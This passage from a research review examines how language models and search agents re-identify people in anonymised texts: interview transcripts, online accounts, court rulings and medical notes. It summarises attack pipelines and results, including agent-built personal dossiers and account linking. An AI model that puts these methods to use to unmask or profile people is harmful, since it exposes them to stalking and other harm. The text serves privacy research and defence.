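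After the 12 tools edited the text, the attacker still re-identified 44% of subjects on average when the text gave the details in standard form, and 69% when it gave them in unusual form, such as slang or odd formatting. When the text had no direct identifier and only hinted at quasi-identifiers, the attacker re-identified 32% of subjects before editing and 28% after, so the tools did almost nothing. With Presidio, the rates in the three conditions were 41%, 77% and 30%. Microsoft's commercial Azure tool did best overall, with 22%, 33% and 21%, but often by deleting harmless text. GPT-4.1, using a prompt that Anthropic publishes for removing personal information, did better than Presidio, with 26%, 58% and 19%, and damaged the text less than Azure.

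Presidio was much weaker outside English. After it processed the easy texts, 48% of subjects were still re-identified in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. With GPT-4.1, the rate was between 24% and 26% in all three languages. Krčo and colleagues also tested a method that repeatedly rewrites the text in response to a simulated attacker. On easy texts, only 2% of subjects were re-identified when the method had the full list of details the attacker would look for, which an editor of a real interview would not have. When it had five of those details, 44% were re-identified.

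In *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with Malaysian census data, names and identity numbers. Averaged over standard and unusual forms of these details, Claude Haiku 4.5 with two prompts left 23% to 29% of subjects re-identified in Malaysian English and Malay. Presidio left 45% in Malaysian English and 40% in Malay, but it reached the lower figure only by badly damaging the text. Its Malay output scored 0.17 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original wording and gives an unchanged text a score of 1. OpenAI's Privacy Filter kept nearly all of the wording, but in Malaysian English it left 18% re-identified when the details were in standard form and 59% when they were not.

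Chew and colleagues also show how much such results depend on the test's design. Their attacker re-identified 5% of subjects from unedited texts that only hinted at the details, but 35% after the researchers rewrote 61 of the 100 texts to strengthen the hints.

RAT-Bench differs from AgentDoxx in two ways that push its results in opposite directions. Its attacker does not have to name anyone, so a rare combination of details counts as re-identification even if no public register lists them next to a name. But its population model covers only nine quasi-identifiers, so a tool loses no points for leaving in other identifying details, such as a cannery fire.

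### Counting everyone in the text

AgentDoxx and RAT-Bench score one subject per text, but many texts describe several people. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) scored each person separately in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*. They used 675 documents about 1,712 people: 144 court judgments from the Text Anonymization Benchmark and 531 short synthetic online texts. After a tool edits a document, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists everyone in it and tries to infer up to 15 kinds of detail about each, including name, age, nationality and occupation. Oh and colleagues then calculate the share of all the details that Claude failed to recover, with half credit for near misses.

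In the judgments, a name-masking model masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers but protected only 33% of the personal details. This shows that counting masked words can make a text look much safer than it is, because the remaining details are the quasi-identifiers an attacker would combine. The 33% score does not mean that a reader could identify two-thirds of the people, because it gives someone's sex as much weight as their passport number, and a single pronoun reveals the sex.

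Other people in the text often got less protection than its main subject. When run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a rewriting method that focuses on one person protected 47.2% of the details about the applicant in each judgment but 36.2% of the details about everyone. A summary of the nurse's interview could likewise protect her brother less than it protects her.

Scores based on what an attacker infers can also reward a bad edit. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026), Duong, Shin and colleagues built a deliberately poor editor that changed every word revealing a person's sex to its opposite, so that "he" became "she". On medical case descriptions, it misled the attacker about the sex of 74% of the people. It ranked as the most private of the editors compared on those texts under a score that counts only the attacker's confidence in the true answer. When Duong and colleagues told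 the attacker about the swap, its average probability for the true answer rose from 25% to 77%.

The false details in AgentDoxx follow no fixed rule, so an attacker could not reverse them like this. But their low score also reflects attackers who were misled, and a more sceptical attacker could still use the true details that the editor missed.

### Filling in the blanks

Masked text shows where something is missing, and an attacker can try to restore it. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, built software that guesses each masked item using passages from a database, which represents the attacker's outside information. On Wikipedia biographies, the software restored 6% of the masked items exactly without a database and about 8% when the database held all of Wikipedia except the biographies. Adding other people's biographies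 raised this to 10%, and adding the original article raised it to 80%.

Restoring masked words did not necessarily reveal the subject. For 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, Charpentier and Lison had another model rank 127 candidate names. With the masks still in place, the right name was among the top ten for 28% of the judgments, compared with 8% expected from random ranking. Filling in the masked words using general background information raised this only to 32%, but it reached 61% when the original judgments were in the database.

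Charpentier and Lison later switched to a small reasoning model and combined its guesses over several passes in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025). On the same 127 judgments, the model restored 15.3% of the masked items with general background and 57.2% when the original judgments were available. For direct identifiers, the figures were 6.6% and 81.5%. The general background was fairly generous because it included articles and blog posts that another model had written about the cases.

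These results are mildly reassuring for a summary of a private interview, because the original transcript is not normally online. But the models were small and worked from fixed databases. An agent with live search would probably restore more of the text, and the AgentDoxx attackers named people without restoring it.

### Limits of these tests

None of these experiments can estimate the risk for an average person. The AgentDoxx subjects had chosen to introduce themselves to strangers online, and 57% of them were journalists, filmmakers, company heads or founders, professors or actors. The facts in their interviews also came from web pages, so a matching source nearly always existed. A veterinary nurse in a fishing town may appear online only in a local news story, and much of what she tells an interviewer will never have been published. A stranger with a search agent would probably find her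 less often than the AgentDoxx figures suggest. Wen and Li also did not test identification by acquaintances or by attackers with access to private registers.

All the AgentDoxx interviews follow the same eight questions about AI at work. Almost half of the facts that surfaced came up in the first answer, where the speaker describes their job. Interviews about illness, debt or family would contain different details, which might be rarer than a job description but harder to find online. Wen and Li have not measured how other questions would change the results. They are withholding the transcripts and the answer key to prevent misuse, and are designing a hosted service where other researchers could run tests.

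The attackers also had explicit instructions to identify the subject, while ordinary readers of a summary usually have other aims. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* measured how much the request matters, using pairs of small tables that had exactly one person in common. GPT-5 linked that person's two records in 13% of cases when the task was a harmless analysis, and in 85% when the user asked it to find anyone who appeared in both tables. Claude 4.5 made the link in 77% of cases without being asked and in 92% when asked. Each table had only ten rows, so a match was much easier to find by accident than a name on the open web.

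## Attacks on released interviews and online accounts

Wen and Li took the questions for AgentDoxx from a collection of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2025. The interviews were conducted by Anthropic Interviewer, a tool introduced the same day in which a model interviews large numbers of people for research. The participants were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative professionals. Anthropic redacted some details and posted the transcripts on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. The transcripts are about the participants and keep their own words.

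The participants had agreed to publication. But Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, points out that Anthropic has not disclosed the full consent process, and that the script for the general workforce included the line "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". A participant could easily have taken this to mean that the published transcript would be anonymous. The scientists also faced a riskier question than the other participants, because the interviewer asked them to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output. Research projects usually end in a publication, so a scientist who answered fully was describing a public document that names its authors.

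### Six of 24 and nine of 33

Li attacked only the scientists' interviews, assuming an attacker who can use anything on the public internet. A model found 24 transcripts, out of 125, that mentioned at least one specific published work. An agent with web search then looked for publications matching each of the 24 and rated its confidence in every candidate. It gave the highest rating in seven cases. Li compared those seven transcripts with the publications on methods, outcomes, timelines and the make-up of the research team, and accepted six of the matches. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

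Finding the publication does not always identify the speaker. Some of the six matches were theses or dissertations, which have a single author, but a paper with five authors leaves five possible speakers unless the speaker's account of their own role narrows the list.

Lermen and colleagues then ran their own agent on transcripts from 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It proposed names for 11 of them. The team rejected two because the transcript contradicted something in the academic's profile, and accepted the other nine. For the remaining 22, the agent either found no confident match or refused the task. The refusals do not show that those transcripts were safe, because an attacker could use a model that does not refuse.

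The same team also tested the agent on people whose identities they could check. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a model strip names, links and account handles from a summary of each user's posts, but the summaries still included employers, universities, interests and the names of people the user knew.

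| Attack | People attempted | Correct | Wrong | Who decided what was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, scientists' interviews | 24 | 6 (25%) | 1 not counted | The researcher, by comparing texts |
| Lermen and colleagues, scientists' interviews | 33 | 9 (27%) | 2 | The researchers, by comparing texts |
| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News users | 338 | 226 (67%) | 25 | The user's own link to LinkedIn |

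The two attacks on the interviews had almost the same success rate. Lermen and colleagues found 50% more matches than Li, but they also tried to identify nine more people, and a difference of two percentage points isn't meaningful with samples this small. The studies also defined success differently. Li counted a success when the agent found the right publication, and Lermen and colleagues when it found the right person.

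The choice of denominator matters far more. Six matches are 25% of the interviews that mentioned a publication but 4.8% of all 125 scientists, and nine matches are 7.2% of the scientists. Neither team attacked the other 1,125 interviews, so neither result gives a rate for the whole collection. If the nine matches are correct, at least 0.7% of all interviewees are identifiable, and probably more, because some of the creative professionals presumably described published work too. People in the general workforce are probably harder to identify, because a description of an office job seldom matches a single web page.

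The Hacker News users were much easier to identify than the scientists. They had written under the same account long enough to leave a detailed record, and they had chosen to link that account to their real names. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, one of academics and one of people discussing their careers, the agent had 25% to 52% recall and 72% to 90% precision.

### Checking a match without the participant

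Nobody outside Anthropic has a record of who gave the interviews. A researcher can disprove a match by finding a contradiction, as Lermen and colleagues did twice, but agreement between a transcript and a paper cannot fully prove one. Two doctoral students in the same laboratory may work on similar problems with the same methods and supervisor, so either could have given the interview. The person checking also already knows the candidate's name and may read vague passages as support. Li had very high confidence in the six accepted matches, but Lermen and colleagues say that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either attack.

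In Li's seventh case, the agent was highly confident, but the project described in the interview seemed to be still under review, so there was no publication to compare it with. The agent had found earlier papers by a largely overlapping group of authors, with methods that led towards the project. Li did not count this as a success, although the speaker may well be one of those authors, and the match could become easy to confirm once the paper appears.

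A researcher could confirm a match by asking the participant, but that would mean contacting someone who may have wanted to stay anonymous. If the match is wrong, it could also mean telling a stranger what someone else said in an interview. An attacker may have better ways to check. For example, a head of department who sees three possible names can remember which of the three was struggling last spring with the analysis described in the interview.

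We also can't count the participants the agents missed, so the attacks show that some participants are identifiable but not that the rest are unidentifiable. Newer agents would probably identify more of them, since Li's attack dates from December 2025 and Lermen and colleagues published theirs in February 2026.

### Anthropic's response

Li sent Anthropic examples of the matches on 5 December 2025, the day after the release, and suggested taking the dataset down, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. According to Li, the dataset's main contact and Anthropic's privacy team replied jointly that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to remain anonymous. They called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic then clarified in the dataset's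 description that the consent covered raw transcripts. It had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

Consent is a reasonable ground for publishing an interview, and it means the attacks did not defeat a promise of anonymity. But the advice to leave out identifying details only helps people who can recognise them. In several of the interviews that Li matched, no single answer identified the project. The interviewer's follow-up questions drew out details until the combination was distinctive. To avoid this, a participant would have had to keep track of the details during the conversation and guess what an agent could find.

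Some of the interviewed scientists criticised the research or AI use of collaborators who had not given consent, and a reader who identifies the speaker can often identify those collaborators from the author list. Li also lists harms to the speakers, some of whom admitted doubts about their technical skills or described uses of AI that a journal or employer might forbid.

### Linking accounts at scale

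The interviews have no answer key, so Lermen and colleagues built tests with known answers. They either removed the links between accounts that their owners had publicly linked or split one person's account in two, then tried to match the accounts or halves. These tests use a fixed pool of candidates instead of the open web, so the researchers can vary the pool's size and measure precision and recall exactly.

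An earlier system, described by Du, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, automated only the first part of such an attack. Its four cooperating agents collected a pseudonymous user's posts and inferred personal attributes from them. Lermen and colleagues report that those inferences were 85% to 92% accurate, but note that linking the attributes to a real person still took manual searches on LinkedIn.

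Their own pipeline automates the linking as well. A model condenses all of an account's posts into a short summary of details about its owner, such as jobs, places, tastes and passing remarks. The software then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and picks the candidates closest to the target. This step takes little compute but is imprecise. For the Norwegian nurse, it might return every veterinary nurse in the region. A model then reads the shortlist and chooses the most likely candidate or none, for example by picking the only nurse who had mentioned a cannery. Finally, the pipeline scores its confidence in the match, and the attacker discards matches below a chosen score. A stricter cut-off raises precision but lowers recall.

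Unlike stylometry, the pipeline relies far more on what people say than on how they write. The reading step matters most when the attacker wants to be nearly certain of a match. In the first test below, the embedding search alone found 4.4% of the accounts at 99% precision, and adding the reading step raised this to 45.1%.

That test started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts. The attacker here, who might be a stalker or an employer, already knows who the person is and wants to find what they have written under a pseudonym. An attacker who starts from a pseudonymous account and wants to identify its owner would need the same link, but the test did not involve naming anyone.

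Another test used 9,781 Reddit users who posted in 2024 in both a large film forum and at least one of five smaller ones. Lermen and colleagues separated each person's activity in the large forum from their activity in the small ones, and kept only the films, opinions and dates. Matching the two sets was much harder, and at 90% precision the pipeline matched just 8.5% of users. On average, a person's two sets had only 2.5 films in common. Recall was 3.1% for people with one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more. An interview summary that mentions one unusual taste is therefore much safer than a file of several interviews with the same person.

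For the last dataset, the researchers split Reddit users' comment histories into an earlier and a later part, leaving out a year between them so that mentions of the same news events would not reveal the match. They tried to match 5,000 earlier parts to the right later parts in a pool of 10,000. At 99% precision, the pipeline matched about a third of the users. Each user wrote both parts under one account and may have repeated favourite topics and anecdotes, whereas someone who opens a second account to hide would probably be more careful.

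Lermen and colleagues summarize their results as up to 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with almost nothing for the best method without a language model. That method was a version of the Netflix attack adapted to each dataset. It was at a disadvantage because Narayanan and Shmatikov had designed the attack for tables of ratings, whereas here it had to work with a list of 332 professional attributes or the names of the forums in which someone had posted. In the LinkedIn test it ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but it could not separate these matches from its mistakes. The comparison shows that language models made free text usable for this kind of attack, but not how a well-built system without them would have performed.

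### Larger pools and missing people

A larger pool contains more people who resemble the target, so an attacker must give up some matches to keep the same precision. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. With the embedding search alone, recall fell from 47.6% to 26.6%. The decline was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the pool size, which fits the theoretical result that the number of details an attacker needs grows only logarithmically. Extrapolating from this trend, Lermen and colleagues estimate recall of about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for a hundred million. The second estimate is for a pool more than a thousand times larger than any they tested.

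These figures assume that every target is somewhere in the pool. An attacker with an anonymous interview usually cannot know this, because the subject may have no relevant web page at all. Let π be the share of targets who are in the pool, T the share of those whom the attack names correctly, W the share of those whom it misnames, and F the share of absent people for whom it offers a name anyway. Then

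precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F).

A hypothetical attack might name the right person for 50% of targets in the candidate pool (T), the wrong person for 5% of them (W), and someone for 5% of targets outside the pool (F). If every target is in the pool, 91% of the names it gives are right. Precision falls to 50% if one target in ten is in the pool, and to 9% if one in a hundred is. The same attack on the same kind of text can be reliable or nearly useless, depending on what share of the subjects are in the pool.

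Lermen and colleagues tested this with 5,000 additional Reddit users who had no counterpart in the pool. They report that the pipeline, without its final ranking step, would still match about 9% of the findable users at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 were findable. This is the weakest of their claims because it depends on the attack having named no one for any of the 5,000 absent users. At those odds, a single wrong name would have pushed the estimated precision below 5%. If the attack wrongly named one absent user in 10,000, a test of this size would more often than not show no errors, yet fewer than one name in ten would be right.

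The argument also affects their broader defence of the tests. They concede that people who link their accounts publicly are easier to find, so the recall figures may be too high for ordinary users. But they expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real attacks, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an average profile. Even if that is true, precision will fall when most targets are missing from the pool.

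### Whether the models had seen the accounts

Language models are trained on large collections of web text, which probably include Hacker News and Reddit. A model might therefore recognise an account because the original posts were in its training data. If so, the experiments would overstate the danger to people whose writing is not in any model's training data.

Lermen and colleagues reply that results improved when the models reasoned for longer, which suggests that memory alone cannot explain them. The evidence is mixed. In the film test, more reasoning raised recall at 90% precision from 5.2% to 8.5%. In the LinkedIn test, it made little difference at 90% precision (54.2% against 55.0%) but raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%. Longer reasoning can also help a model remember something it has read. A cleaner test would use accounts that people opened after the models' training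 data ended.

They also reply that memory does not reduce the threat, since the attack still works on the many platforms whose posts are in the training data. This is true for someone with an old Reddit account but less relevant to a private interview, which is not in any model's training data. For an interview, a model can recall only public facts about the subject, as did the attackers in AgentDoxx that named people without searching. Lermen and colleagues suspect that LinkedIn profiles are not in the training data, in which case the models in their LinkedIn test could have memorized at most one side of the match.

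### What an agent can find out about a known person

Attacks on released interviews and online accounts test whether an attacker can identify a person from a text. How often they succeed depends partly on how much outside information there is to match the text against. An experiment with volunteers by Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) gives some idea of the amount. For *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, published on 1 December, they built an agent that compiles a dossier on one person from public online sources.

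The agent starts with the person's name and enough other information to rule out namesakes, according to Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a report on the Russian security news site SecurityLab. The experiment does not measure re-identification, because the attacker already knows who the person is. The agent's sources included social networks, public registers and commercial databases, some of which hold data from past leaks. It had no access to closed government or company systems.

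The researchers prepared dossiers on about 140 consenting people, 89 of whom read theirs and completed a questionnaire. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 each to produce. The volunteers rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average and estimated that a person would need 30 hours (median) to do the same work. About 80% found at least one fact they considered extremely hard to discover. The agent worked out home addresses, relatives whom the volunteers had never mentioned online and, in one case, an affair. These ratings could be somewhat high, because the people who finished reading their dossiers may have been those with the most interesting ones.

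Paleka and colleagues also compared the agent with three professional investigators, who charged $72 an hour on average, on 88 questions about the family, relationships and location of seven volunteers. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI. They spent about four hours on each volunteer, at an average cost of $284, and answered 55% of the questions correctly. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78% when the researchers let it spend $70. Antipov notes that the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places, as they normally would, and seven volunteers is a very small sample. The cost difference is so large that the agent would probably still be much cheaper in a less favourable comparison.

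For someone editing an interview, the unexpected details in the dossiers matter more than the cost. The dossiers contained many family details that the subjects had never published, because relatives and acquaintances had posted them or because the agent inferred them from scattered facts. Editors tend to assume that such details are safe to keep. One dossier included the disappearance of a volunteer's father years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know about. An editor who asked only the volunteer what was public would have thought it safe to leave in an interview.

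An attacker who has already narrowed the field could also use dossiers to check the remaining names. If a transcript fits a paper's five co-authors, five dossiers at $100 each might show which of them has a brother with the illness mentioned in the interview. Paleka and colleagues did not test this. If it works, a small anonymity set would offer little protection against strangers, who until now would have needed to know the candidates personally.

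The dossiers also contained mistakes, which could lead such an attacker to the wrong person. Almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one error, and a detailed check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or ruled out. In one dossier, the agent identified a family cat's Facebook page as the profile of the volunteer's sister. Another wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements. According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the evaluators judged that 13% of the false statements could cause serious harm. A reader is likely to believe the false statements because nearly everything else in the dossiers is true.

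The same report describes an attempt to mislead the agent by planting false information online about one volunteer. The decoys included an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements, a changed birth year and home town on social media, and slightly altered internship dates on LinkedIn. The agent cross-checked its sources and wrote in the dossier that the person was deliberately obscuring their details. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, which 爱范儿 puts at about 5% more spending on checks. The trial covered one person and small changes, so it cannot show whether a more thorough effort would work. It does suggest that a few false facts offer little protection when an agent can compare them with many true ones.

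## Tests on court rulings and medical notes

Court rulings and medical notes contain many of the same details about people, such as ages, illnesses, jobs and dates. Newspapers report on trials, but the details in a discharge letter seldom appear in public sources. If the risk of re-identification depends on whether an attacker can find the same facts elsewhere, rulings should be easier to attack than medical notes once the names are removed. Researchers have tested both, though rarely with the same attack.

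### Swiss rulings and the press

Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, tested whether language models could name the people in 7,673 rulings from 2019 by Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which publishes its rulings without names. Only the court knows who the parties are, so it checked the plausible guesses. The models named one person correctly.

The models' poor results are limited evidence that the rulings protect people's identities. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, was tested on only 50 of the rulings and kept replying that the text did not contain the person, possibly because OpenAI had trained it not to name people. Most of the other models' answers were words copied from the ruling or not names at all. None of the models could search the web.

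Nyffenegger and colleagues also linked seven rulings to press reports by hand. No single article was enough to identify anyone, but several together were. The models failed on these rulings too, until the researchers added a search over about 1,700 articles, roughly 100 on each case and 1,000 on other matters. GPT-4 then identified five of the seven people, though it gave the full name of only one. It missed the two the researchers had found easiest to identify. Search agents now try both to find press coverage on the open web and to connect it with a ruling. This experiment tested only the second step, because the researchers had made sure that the collection held the answers.

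The models did much better on 10,000 Wikipedia biographies with only the subject's name masked. From a paraphrase of the opening, GPT-4 gave at least part of the right name for 71% of them, and GPT-3.5 did so for 52%. But this task was far easier because the subjects were well known enough to have long articles, which were probably in the models' training data, and every other detail was still in the text.

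According to Nyffenegger's talk on the study, *Anonymität in Gefahr*, a ruling is therefore at risk only if the press covered the case in enough detail, the ruling contains something distinctive, such as the sentence or a medical term, and the model can connect the two. Readers can already make that connection without a model. Over the decade before the study, Switzerland registered at least 18 requests for name changes after convicts had been re-identified.

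Public sources other than newspapers can also be used to re-identify court rulings. Kettiger (2022), in *Stand der Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen in der Schweiz*, describes a 2019 study in which Vokinger and Mühlematter re-identified the drug company in 84% of appeals against official drug prices. According to Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements*, they had collected all 122,218 Supreme Court decisions available online from 2000 to 2018. The study re-identified companies, which are easier to find than people because product information is public.

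Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 test with a search agent. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cites it as the evidence that the risk is low for well-anonymised Swiss rulings. The closest later test with a newer model is by Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*. They replaced each name with a neutral placeholder, then gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B one marked mention and ten candidate names. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The model chose correctly for 63% of mentions in a collection of news and other texts, 34% in European Court of Human Rights judgments, and 12% in German discharge letters.

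Maier and colleagues suggest that the model had memorized the original texts. The news collection exists in many copies, the judgments are public, and access to the letters is restricted. This fits the idea that risk depends on whether a text has a public counterpart, but the result for the letters proves little because the researchers had inserted invented names into letters that were already de-identified. No model could have memorized whom those letters were about.

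### What name detectors leave in German rulings

German courts issue about 1.5 million rulings a year and publish less than 3% of them, mainly because anonymising by hand costs too much. To automate the work, a team at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg trained a detector, software that marks the passages to remove, on rulings each annotated by at least five people. Doan Dang and Werner (2026), in *Wie robust ist die vollautomatische Anonymisierung von Gerichtsentscheidungen?*, report that in appeal-court rulings it found and correctly labelled 99% of personal names but only 53% of quasi-identifiers. Their example of a quasi-identifier is the only red house in a small village. The 53% somewhat understates how many quasi-identifiers the detector found, because a passage that it found but labelled wrongly counts as a miss.

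The detector also did worse on kinds of case it had not been trained on. After training only on tenancy and traffic rulings from local courts, it found 99.2% of the high-risk identifiers, such as names and addresses, in rulings of that kind. It found 95.3% in appeal-court rulings and 83.4% in intellectual-property cases, where song titles and authors' names can identify the parties. Further training on appeal-court rulings raised the average for those rulings to 98.1%. Doan Dang and Werner calculate that an error rate of 5% would create 75,000 data-protection cases a year if Germany published every ruling.

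In FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's report to the project's funder, *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis*, the team concluded that removing high-risk identifiers reliably protects people in local-court rulings, but that rulings from higher courts often need further details removed. Higher courts probably attract more press attention, which is also why Nyffenegger and colleagues chose Switzerland's highest court. According to the report, the detector handles these further details as well, but that is hard to reconcile with its score on quasi-identifiers.

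A model that summarises an unmasked ruling could also include identifiers in the summary. Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2026) call this risk under-explored in *Investigating Privacy Preservation of Language Models in Legal Text Summarization*.

### Replacing names with realistic ones

Medical records are vulnerable in the same way when their facts reach the press. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026; PHI is protected health information, the US legal term) cites Sweeney's 2013 study of hospital data from Washington State. The data listed hospitals, diagnoses and attending doctors but no patient names or addresses. Sweeney used news reports about 81 named patients and found the matching records of 35.

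Most patients never appear in the news, so a stranger's best chance of identifying one is a name that the detector missed. Editors can hide missed names by replacing each detected name with a realistic invented one, called a surrogate, instead of a placeholder. Suppose a detector finds 990 of the 1,000 names in a set of notes. Placeholders would leave only the ten real names visible, whereas surrogates would leave the reader with 1,000 names and no obvious way to tell which ten are real.

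The protection depends on the real names that the detector missed looking like surrogates. If a note calls a patient Mrs Berg five times and Mrs Dahl once, a careful reader may suspect that Dahl is the real name. Published attacks on such text, including the 2019 parrot attack, try to find these missed names. Surrogates also don't remove quasi-identifiers. A letter about the Norwegian nurse's brother could replace his name and still mention Huntington's disease and a sister who is a veterinary nurse.

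Sweeney's Scrub software replaced identifiers with surrogates as early as 1996, according to *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes a newer open tool for clinical notes. MIMIC, a widely used collection of American hospital notes, has bracketed placeholders instead. If software draws a new random surrogate for every mention, researchers can't tell which notes belong to the same patient, so TIDE 2.0 keeps each patient's surrogates consistent across notes. But consistency also helps an attacker, who needs to recognise a patient only once to learn everything the notes contain about them.

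### The "very safe" result for discharge letters

Maier and colleagues tested surrogates on 400 German cardiology discharge letters. They combined 13 detectors, including rule-based software, models trained on clinical text and general language models, and replaced anything that at least one detector marked. Together the detectors missed one of 2,800 mentions of people. However, 9.5% of the letters still contained at least one identifier of a type that the researchers meant to replace. The combination also altered about 13% of the words that were not identifiers.

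The letters lost little of their usefulness in the researchers' tests, but those tests were not very demanding. Software that extracts medications scored about 0.02 lower after the most aggressive replacement, but it had scored only 0.37 out of 1 on the original letters. Another program, which sorts passages into the sections of a letter, scored 0.75 on the originals, and its score fell by 0.07 with surrogates and 0.04 with placeholders.

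The researchers then tried to undo the replacement. Each name always received the same surrogate, so the most frequent surrogate might stand for a very common surname. One attack therefore compared how often each surrogate appeared with a public list of name frequencies, but it identified no one. Another attack used software to compare the words around each person in different documents, to recognise them by the people and topics mentioned near them. On the original letters, this ranked the right person first in 2.7% of attempts. After replacement it never did, and a version trained on labelled examples succeeded in one of 138 attempts (0.7%), no better than chance.

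In a blog post also called *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) wrote that pseudonymising clinical text with a large enough set of detectors "has become very safe". The evidence supports this for names, but not for the other details in a letter. The attackers could not search the web and didn't use outside facts about patients, such as a known operation or a relative's illness. The researchers left all dates in the text, although they warn that dates can identify people and that hospitals should shift them before releasing such letters. Comparing surrounding words hardly worked even on the original letters, because more than half of the patients appeared in only one letter, so its failure after replacement is weak evidence that replacement protects patients.

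E-mails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, were a fairer test of the attack because the same people recur in many messages. The attack ranked the right person first in 72% of attempts on the original text. After replacement, it succeeded in 0.9% of attempts without training and 3.9% with training, compared with 0.03% for guessing. When the researchers replaced only what at least two detectors had marked, the number of real names left in the text rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attack's success rate rose to 5.1%. Maier concludes that hospitals should focus on finding more names rather than on cleverer replacements.

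In the collection of news and other texts, the 13 detectors found 99% of the words in people's names in English, 93% in Chinese and 88% in Arabic. For all types of identifier together, they found 61% of the words in Arabic.

Surrogates appeared to protect the court judgments better than placeholders. In the test with ten candidate names, gpt-oss-120B picked the right name for 34% of mentions with placeholders but only 11% with surrogates, probably because the false names interfered with its recall of the case. However, an attacker who knows the names are invented can remove this advantage by replacing them with placeholders, which produces the same text on which the model scored 34%.

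People who already hold private records are a greater threat to patients than strangers are. Charpentier and Lison also ran their attack on 298 synthetic notes about 85 invented patients. With the names masked, their software placed the right patient among its top ten candidates for 57% of the notes, compared with 12% expected from random ranking. This rose to 78% when the software also had the patients' other notes unmasked, as a hospital employee might. They caution that the patients may have been easier to tell apart because the notes were synthetic.

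### Identifiers that only the hospital recognises

Detection scores depend on a list of correct answers, usually marked by people, and that list can be incomplete. Palacios and colleagues found such gaps in 100 notes from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Stanford's TiDE, a purpose-built tool, found 76% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96% with a prompt that listed the 18 categories of HIPAA's Safe Harbor. Of the 211 it missed, 61 were specific to the institution, such as the hospital's abbreviation, "TCH", or a building name. When the researchers named four such categories in the prompt, the model caught 48 of the 61.

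The language models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, which counted as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of these in context and confirmed that all were identifiers. The researchers then marked the same terms everywhere in the ten notes with the largest disagreement, adding 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. Measured against the corrected list, the standard prompt's score on those ten notes fell from 97% to 85%, while the best institution-specific prompt found 98% of the identifiers.

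These figures probably overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers chose the ten notes for their disagreements. They also wrote the new prompts after studying errors in the same 100 notes, and all the notes came from one hospital. TiDE ran without the list of real patient details it normally uses. On 49 neurology notes with fewer local terms, the best language model did only slightly better than TiDE. But the finding affects other tests too. Maier and colleagues inserted identifiers into letters and scored their detectors only on those, so a ward name or local abbreviation left over from the original letters would not have counted as a miss.

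A hospital also can't assume that a tool will work as well on its notes as it did elsewhere. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a detector that found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from a different source than its training data, while dictionary-based tools found 97%.

Palacios and colleagues argue that a building's name, a rare cancer and a treatment date can together identify a child even after the obvious identifiers are gone. They think the law already covers such cases, because Safe Harbor's last category includes any other unique identifying characteristic. On this reading, the rule is adequate, and the detectors fail because their developers did not give them information about what is distinctive locally.

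Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to the rule itself in *Paradox of De-identification*. They argue that its drafters had tables of categories in mind and concentrated on removing explicit identifiers, so the rule neglects the links between a patient's identity and the details that remain, which a language model can use. A more complete list of local terms would not meet this objection, because those details include diagnoses and family circumstances, which researchers often need. The tests on names cannot settle the dispute. A fair test would give a search agent properly de-identified notes about patients who had consented, and check its guesses against their names.

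### Synthetic notes and membership inference

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by having a model write synthetic notes, which look like real ones but describe no actual patient. Researchers use membership inference to test whether such notes still reveal anything about the patients in the source data. In this test, an attacker who already knows who a person is tries to determine whether that person's record was in the source data. The answer alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on records from an HIV clinic, learning that someone's record was used reveals that they were a patient there.

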